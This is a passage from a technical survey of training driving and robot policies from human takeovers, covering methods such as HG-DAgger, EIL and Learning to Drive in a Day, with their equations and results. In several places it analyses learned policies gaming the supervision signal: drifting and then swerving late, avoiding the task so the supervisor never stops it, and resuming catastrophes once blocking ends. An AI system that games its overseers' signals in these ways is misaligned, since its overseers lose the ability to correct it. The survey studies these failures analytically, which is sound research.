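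In the earlier example, the learner drifts towards a cyclist for eight steps before the driver steers 9 degrees left. HG-DAgger adds the swerve to the data but not the drift, so after retraining the learner may drift as before and then swerve in time. The objective has no penalty for needing a recovery, so this scores no worse than holding a steady line. If the driver finds the late swerve alarming, they will take over earlier in the next round, and the data will then cover more of the drift. If they get used to it, the takeover rate will fall even though the learner still drifts.

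The lack of a penalty for takeovers also has an advantage. HG-DAgger gives the car no incentive to avoid situations that prompt takeovers, so it does not push the car towards refusing difficult turns. Its failures to learn come from drivers not intervening, so a fault that no driver notices never enters the data.

Li and colleagues criticize HG-DAgger and similar methods for doing nothing to reduce the number of takeovers and for wasting the data from the learner's own driving. Their method addresses both problems, and they report that it beat imitation-learning methods by a large margin in simulation.

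### Keeping the learner's own driving

Discarding the learner's driving can also make training unstable. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that a policy retrained without data on its own successful behaviour may change a great deal from one round to the next. It then makes new mistakes where it used to do well, and the corrections collected for the old mistakes help little.

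Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps both kinds of data and gives the corrections more weight. With $\rho_I$ for the distribution of steps under human control and $\rho_R$ for the learner's own steps, the policy trains on the mixture

$$q(s,a) \propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a)$$

Mandlekar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the number of learner steps divided by the number of human steps. If a round yields 9,000 learner steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a learner step. In practice, the software draws equal numbers of learner and human steps for every training update. Copying its own earlier actions keeps the policy close to its previous version, and the corrections change it where the human stepped in.

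The tests used a simulated robot arm, which people watched over the web and corrected by moving a smartphone. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Every policy began with 30 human demonstrations and went through three rounds of corrections.

| Training data after the first 30 demonstrations | Threading, success (%) | Coffee machine, success (%) |
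|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| The same amount of human data as complete demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Corrections and learner's driving, unweighted | 74.7 | not tested |
| Corrections and learner's driving, weighted | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, corrections alone did no better than ordinary demonstrations. Adding the learner's own steps without extra weight did not help either, so the gain came from the balance between the two sets. A weighted policy trained on HG-DAgger's data again reached 87.3 per cent on threading, which shows that the data were good enough but HG-DAgger had used them poorly. All the scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best from any checkpoint in a training run.

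It is uncertain how far this carries over to cars. The weighting relies on people taking over just before a narrow, precise step such as inserting the pod, and Mandlekar and colleagues note that keeping a car on the road tolerates much more error. Late takeovers are also a problem because intervention-weighted regression trains the policy to repeat what the learner did before them, including the eight steps of drift towards the cyclist, whereas HG-DAgger discards those steps. To use this weighting on a car, engineers would first have to remove the steps just before each takeover.

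HG-DAgger also leaves the learner's rejected command unused. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains a driving model to copy an expert's corrections, as in DAgger. It then trains the model on preference pairs built from the takeover data, which teach it to favour the expert's driving.

### Letting the software request corrections

A robot-gated method can train the policy on corrections in the same way, changing only who decides when the human drives: the software makes that decision. In *ThriftyDAgger*, the supervisor sets a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps. The software then sets its limits for unfamiliarity and risk so that about 1 per cent of the situations it has already visited exceed each limit.

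On a simulated task of fitting a ring over a peg, the *ThriftyDAgger* policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for cloning. It also used about twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, 43.6 against 20.3, because the software kept the human in control for longer after asking for help. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with *ThriftyDAgger* and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, where people had to watch all three robots at once. These are robot-arm tasks, in which the robot can wait for help, which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour cannot do.

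Cai and colleagues' adaptive intervention mechanism, which they tested on simulated driving, learns a score for how likely the human is to step in. Training pushes the score towards $-1$ for the human's action and towards $+1$ for a learner action that differs from it by more than a set amount. The software requests help when the score is among the highest 5 per cent for situations the learner has visited. A second training term carries high scores back to earlier steps, so the request can come before the mistake. As the learner's driving approaches the human's, the scores fall and the requests become rarer.

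With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, Cai and colleagues' mechanism reached a success rate of 82 per cent on unseen roads, close to the expert's own 84 per cent. HG-DAgger reached 61 per cent and *ThriftyDAgger* 58. The comparison depends on what counts as involvement. For HG-DAgger, Cai and colleagues count every step, because the expert has to watch throughout, though only about 900 of the 2,000 steps were corrections. For their own mechanism they count only the steps in which the expert helped, so it trained for about 7,700 steps, with the expert driving about 1,900 and the learner about 5,800. This is reasonable if the supervisor can do other work while the learner drives, but safety drivers on public roads have to watch either way, so the mechanism saves them little of that time. The expert was also a neural network. Cai and colleagues ran no tests with people, and they acknowledge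 that human corrections may be faulty.

In robot-gated training too, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the expert's takeover as a key influence on data quality and on how much the policy improves.

### Two driving systems from 2026

*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the DAgger loop to driving models built on large pretrained networks, in the simulator CARLA. Human drivers corrected the models' errors with a keyboard, mostly at junctions and in turns. The paper also defines a rule that starts a takeover when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The sum grows when the car is closer to an obstacle than it would be on the desired path, when it strays from its route, and when its state differs from the desired one.

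From these data a small network learns two things: the human's commands and the probability $P_{to}$ that a takeover is due. Its label for the probability comes from the rule, so the network learns when the rule would fire, which may differ from when a person would worry. When the car drives alone, the system mixes the original model's command with the imitated human command:

$$\pi_{opt}(s) = P_{to}(s)\,\pi_{human}(s) + \bigl(1-P_{to}(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{base}(s)$$

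Mixing smooths transitions, but it can average two sound plans into a bad one. If the base model would pass a stopped van on the right, the imitated human would pass it on the left, and $P_{to}$ is 0.5, the car steers straight at the van.

Shi and colleagues report that driving scores on the long test routes rose by 32 to 47 per cent for three base models. In their abstract, they also report that traffic violations fell at the same time. The driving score on these routes is the share of the route completed multiplied by a violation score, which is higher when the car breaks fewer rules.

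| Base model | Driving score, before and after | Route completed (%), before and after | Violation score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructNav | 20.5, 30.1 | 31.7, 49.9 | 0.698, 0.625 |
| LFG | 24.2, 31.9 | 38.9, 46.9 | 0.673, 0.642 |
| LMDrive | 27.0, 35.6 | 46.9, 54.8 | 0.724, 0.650 |

The violation score got worse for all three models, and the whole improvement came from driving further. A car that drives further has more chances to break a rule, so the driving may be no worse per kilometre. Still, the results on these routes do not support the claim of fewer violations. On the two sets of shorter routes, the violation score improved for every model.

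The number of corrections mattered more than who made them. LMDrive's driving score on the long routes was 26.5 with at most 1,500 frames of human driving, slightly below its score with none. Shi and colleagues suggest that so few examples lead the network to misjudge when a takeover is needed. Corrections from experienced drivers gave a driving score only 3.1 per cent higher than corrections from inexperienced ones, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the simulated tasks. When they trained once on a fixed data set instead of collecting corrections in rounds, the score dropped to 12.7.

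In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), also working in CARLA, try to solve the problem of HG-DAgger's lack of data from before the takeover. Their expert is a program with access to the exact positions of everything in the simulation. They first checked the commands that such an expert proposes just before a collision, and found that about 30 per cent would still have led to a crash. The expert mostly braked along its planned route, even when the car could no longer stop in time.

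Their replacement tries paths shifted sideways by increasing amounts and, inside junctions, several lower speeds. It predicts each outcome with a simple model of the car's motion and keeps only plans that avoid the collision and stay in permitted lanes. The policy then learns what to do before the failure as well as after it. The program also ignores anything outside the learner's field of view, so that the learner does not have to copy reactions to things it cannot see. On a benchmark of long routes, the method raised the starting model's driving score from 22 to 44. On unfamiliar scenarios, the success rate rose from 55 to 66 per cent.

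Zhong and colleagues collect their data in two separate runs. In the first, the expert takes over close to the last moment when it can still prevent a collision. In the second, it waits until the learner has crashed, left its lane or run a red light. They keep the runs separate because an early takeover can prevent failures the learner would otherwise have made. A safety driver on a public road can supply only the first kind of data.

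## Learning from the moments when the driver does nothing

HG-DAgger discards the learner's own driving, which makes up most of the drive once the learner is competent. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses this driving as well. EIL treats inaction as feedback, assuming that the driving was good enough whenever a person could have taken over but did not. A longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds proofs, a counter-example to HG-DAgger and a test with an inconsistent expert.

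### What the method assumes about the supervisor

Spencer and colleagues assume that the human regards some driving as good enough, represented by a set $\mathcal{G}$ of pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. For example, when the car is half a metre from the kerb, holding the wheel straight can be in $\mathcal{G}$ while steering towards the kerb is not. The human doesn't intervene while the learner stays in $\mathcal{G}$, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as the learner leaves $\mathcal{G}$, the human takes over and drives the car back into it.

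For training, the learner's run ends at the takeover. The steps after that are stored separately as the human's driving, so the two drivers' actions are not mixed, as they are in an ordinary log.

### The objective is to avoid takeovers

The learner should spend little time outside $\mathcal{G}$, and it should match the human's corrections. With the notation used for HG-DAgger, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{(s,\pi(s))\notin\mathcal{G}\}\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^I_\pi}\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi_H(s)\}\bigr]$$

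Here $d_\pi$ is the distribution of situations the learner reaches while driving, $d^I_\pi$ is the distribution of situations the human passes through during corrections, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. HG-DAgger has only the second term.

The first term directly penalizes takeovers, because under the assumptions the human takes the wheel exactly when the learner leaves $\mathcal{G}$. It does not include collisions, so a crash counts against the learner only if the human would have objected to the driving that led to it.

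Spencer and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, there are often several acceptable ways to drive a stretch of road, and the supervisor does not much care which one the car uses. Second, finding the border between acceptable and unacceptable driving takes far less data than finding the best action in every situation, which would require asking the human each time.

### Three labels and a cost function

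An EIL policy scores each action with a learned cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and takes the action with the lowest cost. Unlike the action value in reinforcement learning, which is also written $Q$, this cost is better when lower, involves no reward, and does not have to satisfy the Bellman equation. A threshold $B$ separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. Its exact value does not matter, and Spencer and colleagues use 0.

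Each step of a run gets one or more labels, and each label puts a constraint on the cost.

| Label | Steps | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The learner's driving, except for a window before a takeover | $Q_\theta(s,a)\le B$ | $\max(0,\ Q_\theta(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | The window before the takeover and, optionally, the start of the correction | $Q_\theta(s,a)>B$ | $\max(0,\ B-Q_\theta(s,a))$ |
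| Correction | All of the human's driving | $Q_\theta(s,a_h)<Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\ Q_\theta(s,a_h)-Q_\theta(s,a'))$ |

The last column lists hinge penalties, which are zero while the constraint holds and then grow in proportion to the violation. They replace the objective's yes-or-no counts, which don't show a training algorithm what small adjustment would help.

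The beginning of a correction can have two labels. A hard swerve may be the best action available in a situation the car should never have been in, so the learner should copy the swerve and also avoid the situation.

Take a run of 50 steps that ends in a takeover, with the last 20 per cent labelled bad. Steps 1 to 40 are then good enough and steps 41 to 50 are bad. If the car spent the last eight steps drifting towards a cyclist, as in the earlier example, the window covers the whole drift plus two sound steps before it. Let $B$ be 0 and $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose that the cost function currently gives these scores:

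| Step | Label | Cost before retraining | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Good enough | Learner's action: 0.3 | $\max(0,\ 0.3-0)=0.3$ |
| 45 | Bad | Learner's action: −0.5 | $\max(0,\ 0+0.5)=0.5$ |
| 51 | Correction | Human's action, left: 0.1; straight: −0.4; right: 0.6 | $\max(0,\ 0.1+0.4)+\max(0,\ 0.1-0.6)=0.5$ |

The three steps add 1.3 to the total. Retraining lowers the cost of the acceptable driving at step 12, raises the cost of the drift at step 45, and gives steering left at step 51 a lower cost than going straight.

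Because the cost function does not use the Bellman equation, the method assigns blame only to actions within the window before a takeover. If a car enters a bend too fast and the driver reacts three seconds later, a one-second window misses the entry to the bend, and the method labels it good enough. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, make the general point that an action can draw no takeover at the time and still lead to situations where a takeover is unavoidable.

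The published penalties also have no margin, so a cost function that scores every action at exactly the threshold $B$ incurs no penalty, even though it does not distinguish between actions. If $B$ is 0 and the cost function is a weighted sum, setting all the weights to zero produces this result. Engineers usually prevent it by requiring a margin, for instance that bad steps score at least 1 above the threshold and good steps at least 1 below. The experiments produced working policies, so training evidently did not settle on this solution there.

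### What the regret guarantee covers

EIL borrows its guarantee from DAgger and, like DAgger, retrains after each round on all the labels collected so far. The regret $\gamma_N$ after $N$ rounds is the average penalty that the successive policies incurred, each on its own driving, minus the average penalty $\epsilon_N$ that the best single set of parameters would have incurred on the same data. If the regret shrinks towards zero, the sequence does almost as well as a choice made with hindsight. The best policy in a sequence cannot be worse than the average, so at least one policy $\theta$ in it satisfies

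$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\bigl[\ell(s,a,\theta)\bigr]\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty, measured as in DAgger on the situations that the policy reaches itself.

The guarantee concerns penalties, and the useless cost function just described has a penalty of zero, so the bound does not by itself imply that takeovers will become rare. The proof also assumes a convex cost function, which a neural network is not, though Spencer and colleagues note that the same update can be applied to networks. They say regret shrinks at a rate of roughly $1/N$, but only for strongly convex penalties, and hinge penalties alone are not strongly convex.

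The same argument applies to each term of the objective separately. With only the first term, the bound holds even if the supervisor has just a stop button. HG-DAgger uses only the second term, and its bound covers how well the learner copies corrections but not how often it needs them.

The counter-example in the appendix of the longer paper shows how that can go wrong. At the start, the learner can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches a second place where it can again go left or right, but the human considers that place unacceptable, always takes over there, and demonstrates going left. Spencer and colleagues count one penalty point for each bad state and each wrongly copied action:

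| Choice at the start | Choice at the second place | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for miscopied corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

A method that minimizes only the last column does not favor going right at the start over a policy that the human must rescue on every run. EIL uses both columns and goes right. The example is somewhat unfair to HG-DAgger, because Kelly and colleagues' version keeps the human's initial demonstrations, and one demonstration from the start would have shown the right turn. On real roads, though, the demonstrations will not cover every place where a bad stretch begins.

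### A model car and one minute of human driving

The tests used a one-tenth-scale car that located itself on a map made beforehand with lidar, a laser range sensor. At each step it chose among 64 paths, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long. Each path's penalty was a weighted sum of five quantities: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance to the nearest obstacle, its distance to the route, and a constant. The window of bad steps was also 15 steps long, to match the path length, because the car had usually planned to go to a bad place for that long before it got there.

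Spencer and colleagues compared EIL with behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. Every method started with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. Each trained separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, in runs of 50 to 70 steps.

In simulation, the expert was a program with hand-tuned weights for the same five quantities. It took over when the cost of the learner's action exceeded a limit and handed back control when the cost fell below it, so its behaviour matched the method's assumptions exactly. Under these favourable conditions, EIL made better choices than the other three methods, both for the same amount of total driving and for the same amount of expert driving. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same amount of total driving but needed fewer expert actions.

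On the real car, with a human expert, the picture was less clear. These are the results for the right turn:

| Method | Human-driven steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
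| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

The 311 steps are the basis for the claim that EIL learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control. "From scratch" needs qualifying, because the program had to learn five weights, two of them for quantities that refer directly to obstacles and boundaries, on a single bend that it had already seen driven once. At the same pace, all 1,120 steps took nearly four minutes, and the human had to watch throughout.

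HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL. The longer paper says that the real car confirmed EIL's advantage in simulation, but the table supports this only for smoothness. HG-DAgger's car weaved, and Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which was mostly jerky recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that nobody interrupted. They had told the expert to judge the driving by collisions and jerkiness, so the takeovers carried information about both.

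Both learned policies drove closer to obstacles than the human did, and EIL's drove slightly closer than HG-DAgger's. This is consistent with EIL's objective, which doesn't reward clearance beyond what keeps the human from intervening. However, the difference between the two policies is small and comes from one trained car per method.

In the peer reviews that the conference Robotics: Science and Systems published with the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, reviewers questioned whether this comparison is fair. One objected that HG-DAgger had trained on half as many steps. That matters less for the smoothness figures, which come from policies that had all gone through 24 rounds. Another reviewer suggested that EIL took longer because it was in effect learning two tasks, avoiding collisions and driving straight.

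### An eager expert, a passive one and an inconsistent one

In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the expert took over and compared the results after 200 steps. An expert who took over at the slightest fault kept the learner from making the mistakes it needed to learn from and had to do more of the driving. If the expert drives all the time, the method becomes cloning. An expert who almost never took over provided no corrections or demonstrations, and the learner did not improve. The best results came from a threshold between these extremes.

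These experts were all consistent. Spencer and colleagues' longer paper adds a test with a less consistent one, in a simple racing game where the learner steers left, right or straight from a coarse image. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its scores often differed widely between situations that looked alike, so some bad driving was labelled good enough and some good driving was labelled bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving, and their final policies depended heavily on the starting weights. Spencer and colleagues take this as an indication of how a novice supervisor might affect the method.

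### When silence is not approval

Suppose a safety driver looks at a screen for three seconds while the car passes a row of parked vehicles with 20 centimetres to spare, and nothing happens. At ten steps a second, EIL receives 30 steps labelled good enough, and retraining pushes their cost below the threshold. HG-DAgger would only miss a correction because of this lapse, but EIL learns that passing this close is acceptable.

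One of Spencer and colleagues' reviewers observed that people cannot watch constantly, especially where one or two seconds matter, and pointed to crashes of supervised cars. In the 2020 paper, Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision requires alertness and announce a user study on less consistent experts. In the longer paper, they use the racing-game program instead and leave differences between human experts to future work.

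A hazard that the driver cannot see has the same effect. If the car passes a delivery van at 50 kilometres an hour while a child is standing behind the van, an attentive driver who cannot see the child does not intervene, and the speed goes into the log as acceptable. A car whose sensors detect the child may brake, but the driver, who sees an empty road, may press the accelerator. EIL then labels the braking bad, along with the window of steps before it.

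Drivers who take over early, as a precaution, cause the opposite error. The window before the takeover then contains acceptable driving, which the learner comes to avoid. This extra caution can still do harm. If a driver always takes over before motorway merges, the car may learn to score every approach to a merge as bad, and it collects little experience of merging.

Mixed intervention habits are worse than uniformly eager ones. When engineers pool data from drivers who disagree about when to intervene, the same driving appears under both labels, and only a cost of exactly $B$ avoids both penalties, no matter how many drivers objected. Corrections can also conflict. A reviewer pointed out that if a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the cost function would have to rank left below right and right below left.

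*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a speed-control system from a Porsche team that decided against this kind of method because ordinary drivers are too inconsistent. The team kept only EIL's idea that bad driving starts before the takeover, and adjusted the car's speed at particular places on the route. In a simulator, 43 drivers intervened for an average of 23 per cent of driving time with the adapted system, down from 55 per cent without adaptation, and their satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Every driver used the unadapted system first, so some of the change may reflect practice. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo the effects. The researchers measured satisfaction and takeovers but not safety, and the adapted car could drive faster than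 its displayed speed if the driver had done so before.

### Modelling why the human stays silent

Instead of assuming that silence means approval, one can estimate how likely a person was to speak up. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do this for robots that handle objects. In their model, the human compares the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and takes over with probability

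$$\Phi\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi(s)}[Q(s,a')]-c\bigr)$$

Higher values of $Q$ are better, $\hat\pi$ is the behaviour the human expects from the robot, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the human's action is worth 5, the expected robot action 3 and the effort is 1, the human takes over with a probability of about 84 per cent. If the effort is 3, the probability falls to 16 per cent, and the lack of a takeover is then only weak evidence about the quality of the robot's action.

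The training procedure fits the policy and the human's mental model of the robot together, using both the corrections and the steps without an intervention. In a study with ten people supervising a real robot arm, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained to classify them, and better than always predicting that none would happen. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers, and that it assumes people know what the robot will do. For a car, the model would also need a term for attention, because a driver who is looking at a screen does not take over, even if doing so would take little effort and the driver has a good idea of what the car does.

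### Good enough for what?

Even a perfectly attentive driver's interventions may not fully define the task. In experiments by Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A reinforcement-learning method trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Similarly, if safety drivers take over only when there is danger, crawling behind a cyclist for ten kilometres counts as acceptable driving.

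Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy can be described by the share of its time it spends in each situation taking each action, and the possible combinations of shares form a many-sided solid. The expected number of takeovers varies linearly across the solid, so the policies with the fewest takeovers form one of its faces, edges or corners. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy has the fewest takeovers, but if the supervisor objects to only one bad action, the policies with the fewest takeovers form a large face, and many of them never do the task.

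They penalize the learner for straying from its starting policy as well as for takeovers. The learner then settles near the policy that avoids takeovers while changing least from the starting one, and the lander lands successfully. The method also held up when the supervisor reacted a fixed number of steps late, while the takeover-avoiding method got worse. It depends on a starting policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. When it started from one trained only on the supervisor's stops, the success rate stayed at nearly 50 per cent. The researchers did not test EIL, and all of their supervisors were programs.

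EIL is less exposed to this problem than a method that learns from a stop button alone, because its second term makes the learner copy what the human does after taking over. But that term covers only the situations in which people took over, so for the crawling car to learn to overtake, someone has to take the wheel because it is driving too slowly.

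## Reinforcement learning in which a takeover ends the run or costs a penalty

Reinforcement learning does not need EIL's fixed window before a takeover, because the Bellman equation passes part of the takeover's cost back to all earlier steps. The discount factor determines how much reaches each one.

### Three ways to charge for a takeover

Let $r_t$ be the reward for driving at step $t$, for example the distance covered, and let $y_t$ be 1 if a takeover begins at that step and 0 otherwise. The simplest design ends the run. If the driver takes over at step $T$, the learner maximizes

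$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

When a takeover ends the run without a separate penalty, the learner loses the reward it would have collected afterwards, so the loss equals the value of the situation in which the driver stepped in. This discourages takeovers only if driving earns a positive reward. If engineers subtracted a point for every second of travel, an early takeover would reduce the total deduction, and training would encourage takeovers.

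In the second design the run continues once the driver hands back control, and each takeover costs a fixed amount $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda\,y_t)\right]$$

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same objective for a robot arm. The penalty $\lambda$ sets how heavily takeovers count against driving reward, and engineers have to choose both its value and which steps of a takeover to count. If $y_t$ is 1 only at the first step, a ten-second correction gets the same penalty as a one-second one, but if it is 1 until the driver lets go, longer corrections get larger penalties.

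The third design applies the constraint described earlier to takeovers. The learner maximizes its driving reward subject to a cap $d$ on the expected number of takeovers per run:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t y_t\right]\le d$$

The algorithm again subtracts $\lambda y_t$ from the reward, but it adjusts $\lambda$ after each round $n$ according to the average number of takeovers per run, $\bar y_n$:

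$$\lambda_{n+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_n+\eta\,(\bar y_n-d)\bigr)$$

If the cap is one takeover per run, the average is three and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the penalty rises by 0.2 in that round. It keeps rising until the average reaches one, and it falls when the average is below one.

A cap on takeovers is easier to state in ordinary terms than a penalty, but it is difficult to enforce once takeovers are rare. If the cap is one takeover per 1,000 kilometres, a policy averages exactly that rate, and takeovers occur independently, a 1,000-kilometre test will contain none about 37 per cent of the time and two or more about 26 per cent of the time, so the multiplier rises and falls by chance.

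Researchers more often apply constraints of this kind to collisions and other unsafe behaviour than to takeovers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) compares its method in a driving simulator with two baselines, a multiplier-based learner and a learner that a rule-based expert overrides. Neither baseline limits how often a human takes over.

### Learning to Drive in a Day

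In 2018, Kendall and colleagues at Wayve carried out what they describe as the first deep reinforcement learning on a real car. Each run ended when the safety driver took over. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kilograms, had one camera on the roof and did all its computing on board. It had to follow the lane along 250 metres of private road.

The algorithm was tuned in a simulator that generated random country roads. The learner could reliably follow a lane there within ten runs, and a conservative rule for ending runs produced better policies. On the real road, the safety driver took over when the car had left its lane and could no longer recover. Software also ended the run if the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour, so the reward for speed could not push it beyond that. The driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane while the computer made 250 training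 updates, which took about 25 seconds.

The algorithm trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each action. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,(1-z_t)\,Q\bigl(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the run ended at that step. The takeover affects learning only through $z_t$, which removes all future reward from the sum.

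During training, the software added random noise to the policy's commands so that the car would try different steering. Larger disturbances expose the learner to more situations, but small ones that die away quickly are easier for the safety driver to anticipate.

The researchers trained one policy on raw camera images and another on images compressed by a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. The autoencoder first learned from five runs of random driving. The researchers compared both policies with random commands and with driving straight ahead at constant speed.

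| Policy | Training runs | Training distance (m) | Training time (min) | Takeovers in test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | – | – | – | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 11 | 22.7 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 | 37 | 1 | 143.2 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 | 15 | 0 | – |

The policy trained on compressed images completed the road after training runs that averaged about 18 metres and together covered less than the road's length. The result is striking for so little data, but the car was tested on the same road it trained on, and the table gives each model's best performance. Compression had made little difference in the simulator, where the images were simpler.

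The safety driver ran the experiment with four commands. "Train" started a run with noise and learning, "test" started one without either, "done" ended the session, and "undo" restored the model to its state before the last run. The undo command relies on the driver's honesty and judgement, because undoing a run in which the car was at fault also erases that fault from the model's training.

Kendall and colleagues point out that the signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer. With one takeover per 100 kilometres, a car that drives at 50 kilometres an hour and makes ten decisions a second takes 72,000 steps between takeovers. They also note that the reward does not depend on where the car is supposed to go, and they suggest tying it to the navigation command so that the car does not learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres.

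### How far ahead the reward reaches

Kendall and colleagues write that the value of a state "corresponds to the average distance travelled before an infraction". That would be true without discounting, since speed added up over time is distance. But they used a discount factor of 0.9, so the value covers a much shorter stretch of driving.

At a constant speed $v$ and with steps of length $\Delta t$, a car that a driver will take over after $T$ steps has the value, in metres,

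$$V=v\,\Delta t\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

A diagram of the system is labelled "10Hz", which probably means ten commands a second. If so, at 10 kilometres an hour the car covers 0.278 metres per step. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10, the value at that speed cannot exceed 2.78 metres, the distance the car covers in one second.

| Distance to the takeover (m) | Time to the takeover (s) | Value (m) |
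|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.81 |
| 5.6 | 2 | 2.44 |
| 13.9 | 5 | 2.76 |
| 250 | 90 | 2.78 |

The value differs between a takeover one second away and one two seconds away, but hardly differs between a takeover five seconds away and no takeover on the whole road. Even if the label means something else and the car decided only twice a second, the value would cover just five seconds of driving, or less than 14 metres.

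Under this objective, a car that drives at 9.1 kilometres an hour and needs a takeover after five seconds scores slightly better than one that drives at 9.0 and never needs a takeover. Ending the run removes the reward expected from continuing, so a takeover can never lower the score by more than the equivalent of 2.78 metres of driving, however serious the failure.

The discount factor's short reach probably did little harm in this experiment. A car that steers wrongly on a narrow road leaves its lane within a second or two, and most training runs were short enough for the takeover to register. If the mistake comes earlier, such as choosing the wrong lane 200 metres before a junction, a discount factor this low would not connect the takeover with the choice. At ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 would extend the reach to about ten seconds, and 0.999 would extend it to about 100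 seconds.

### What happens when takeovers become rare

A year earlier, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) had tested whether a learner keeps avoiding penalized actions once penalties become rare. The learners played the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. A human watched every frame for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as moving the Pong paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The software executed a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty in place of its reward.

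One version of the learner had its catastrophic actions blocked only at first. After that, it was still penalized for each catastrophe but no longer prevented from causing one, like a car whose safety driver has left. It continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate in all three games, even though in Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than any reward it could gain by causing one.

Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to forgetting. A network that keeps learning from ordinary play gradually forgets what it learned from rare disasters, until it attempts one again. A learner that had mastered the game attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game with learning on, 0.003 with learning off, and none when learning was off and it always chose its most probable action. As training continued after mastery, the policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action moved between one in a billion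 and 0.3.

For cars, this suggests that developers should keep old takeovers in the training data and freeze a policy before testing it without a driver, since a test gives little information about a policy that has kept learning afterward.

Human supervision also takes longer when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed as examples. In Pong this was $0.8\text{ s}\times166\times120$, about four hours. Once the learner was good, it attempted only one catastrophe in about 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

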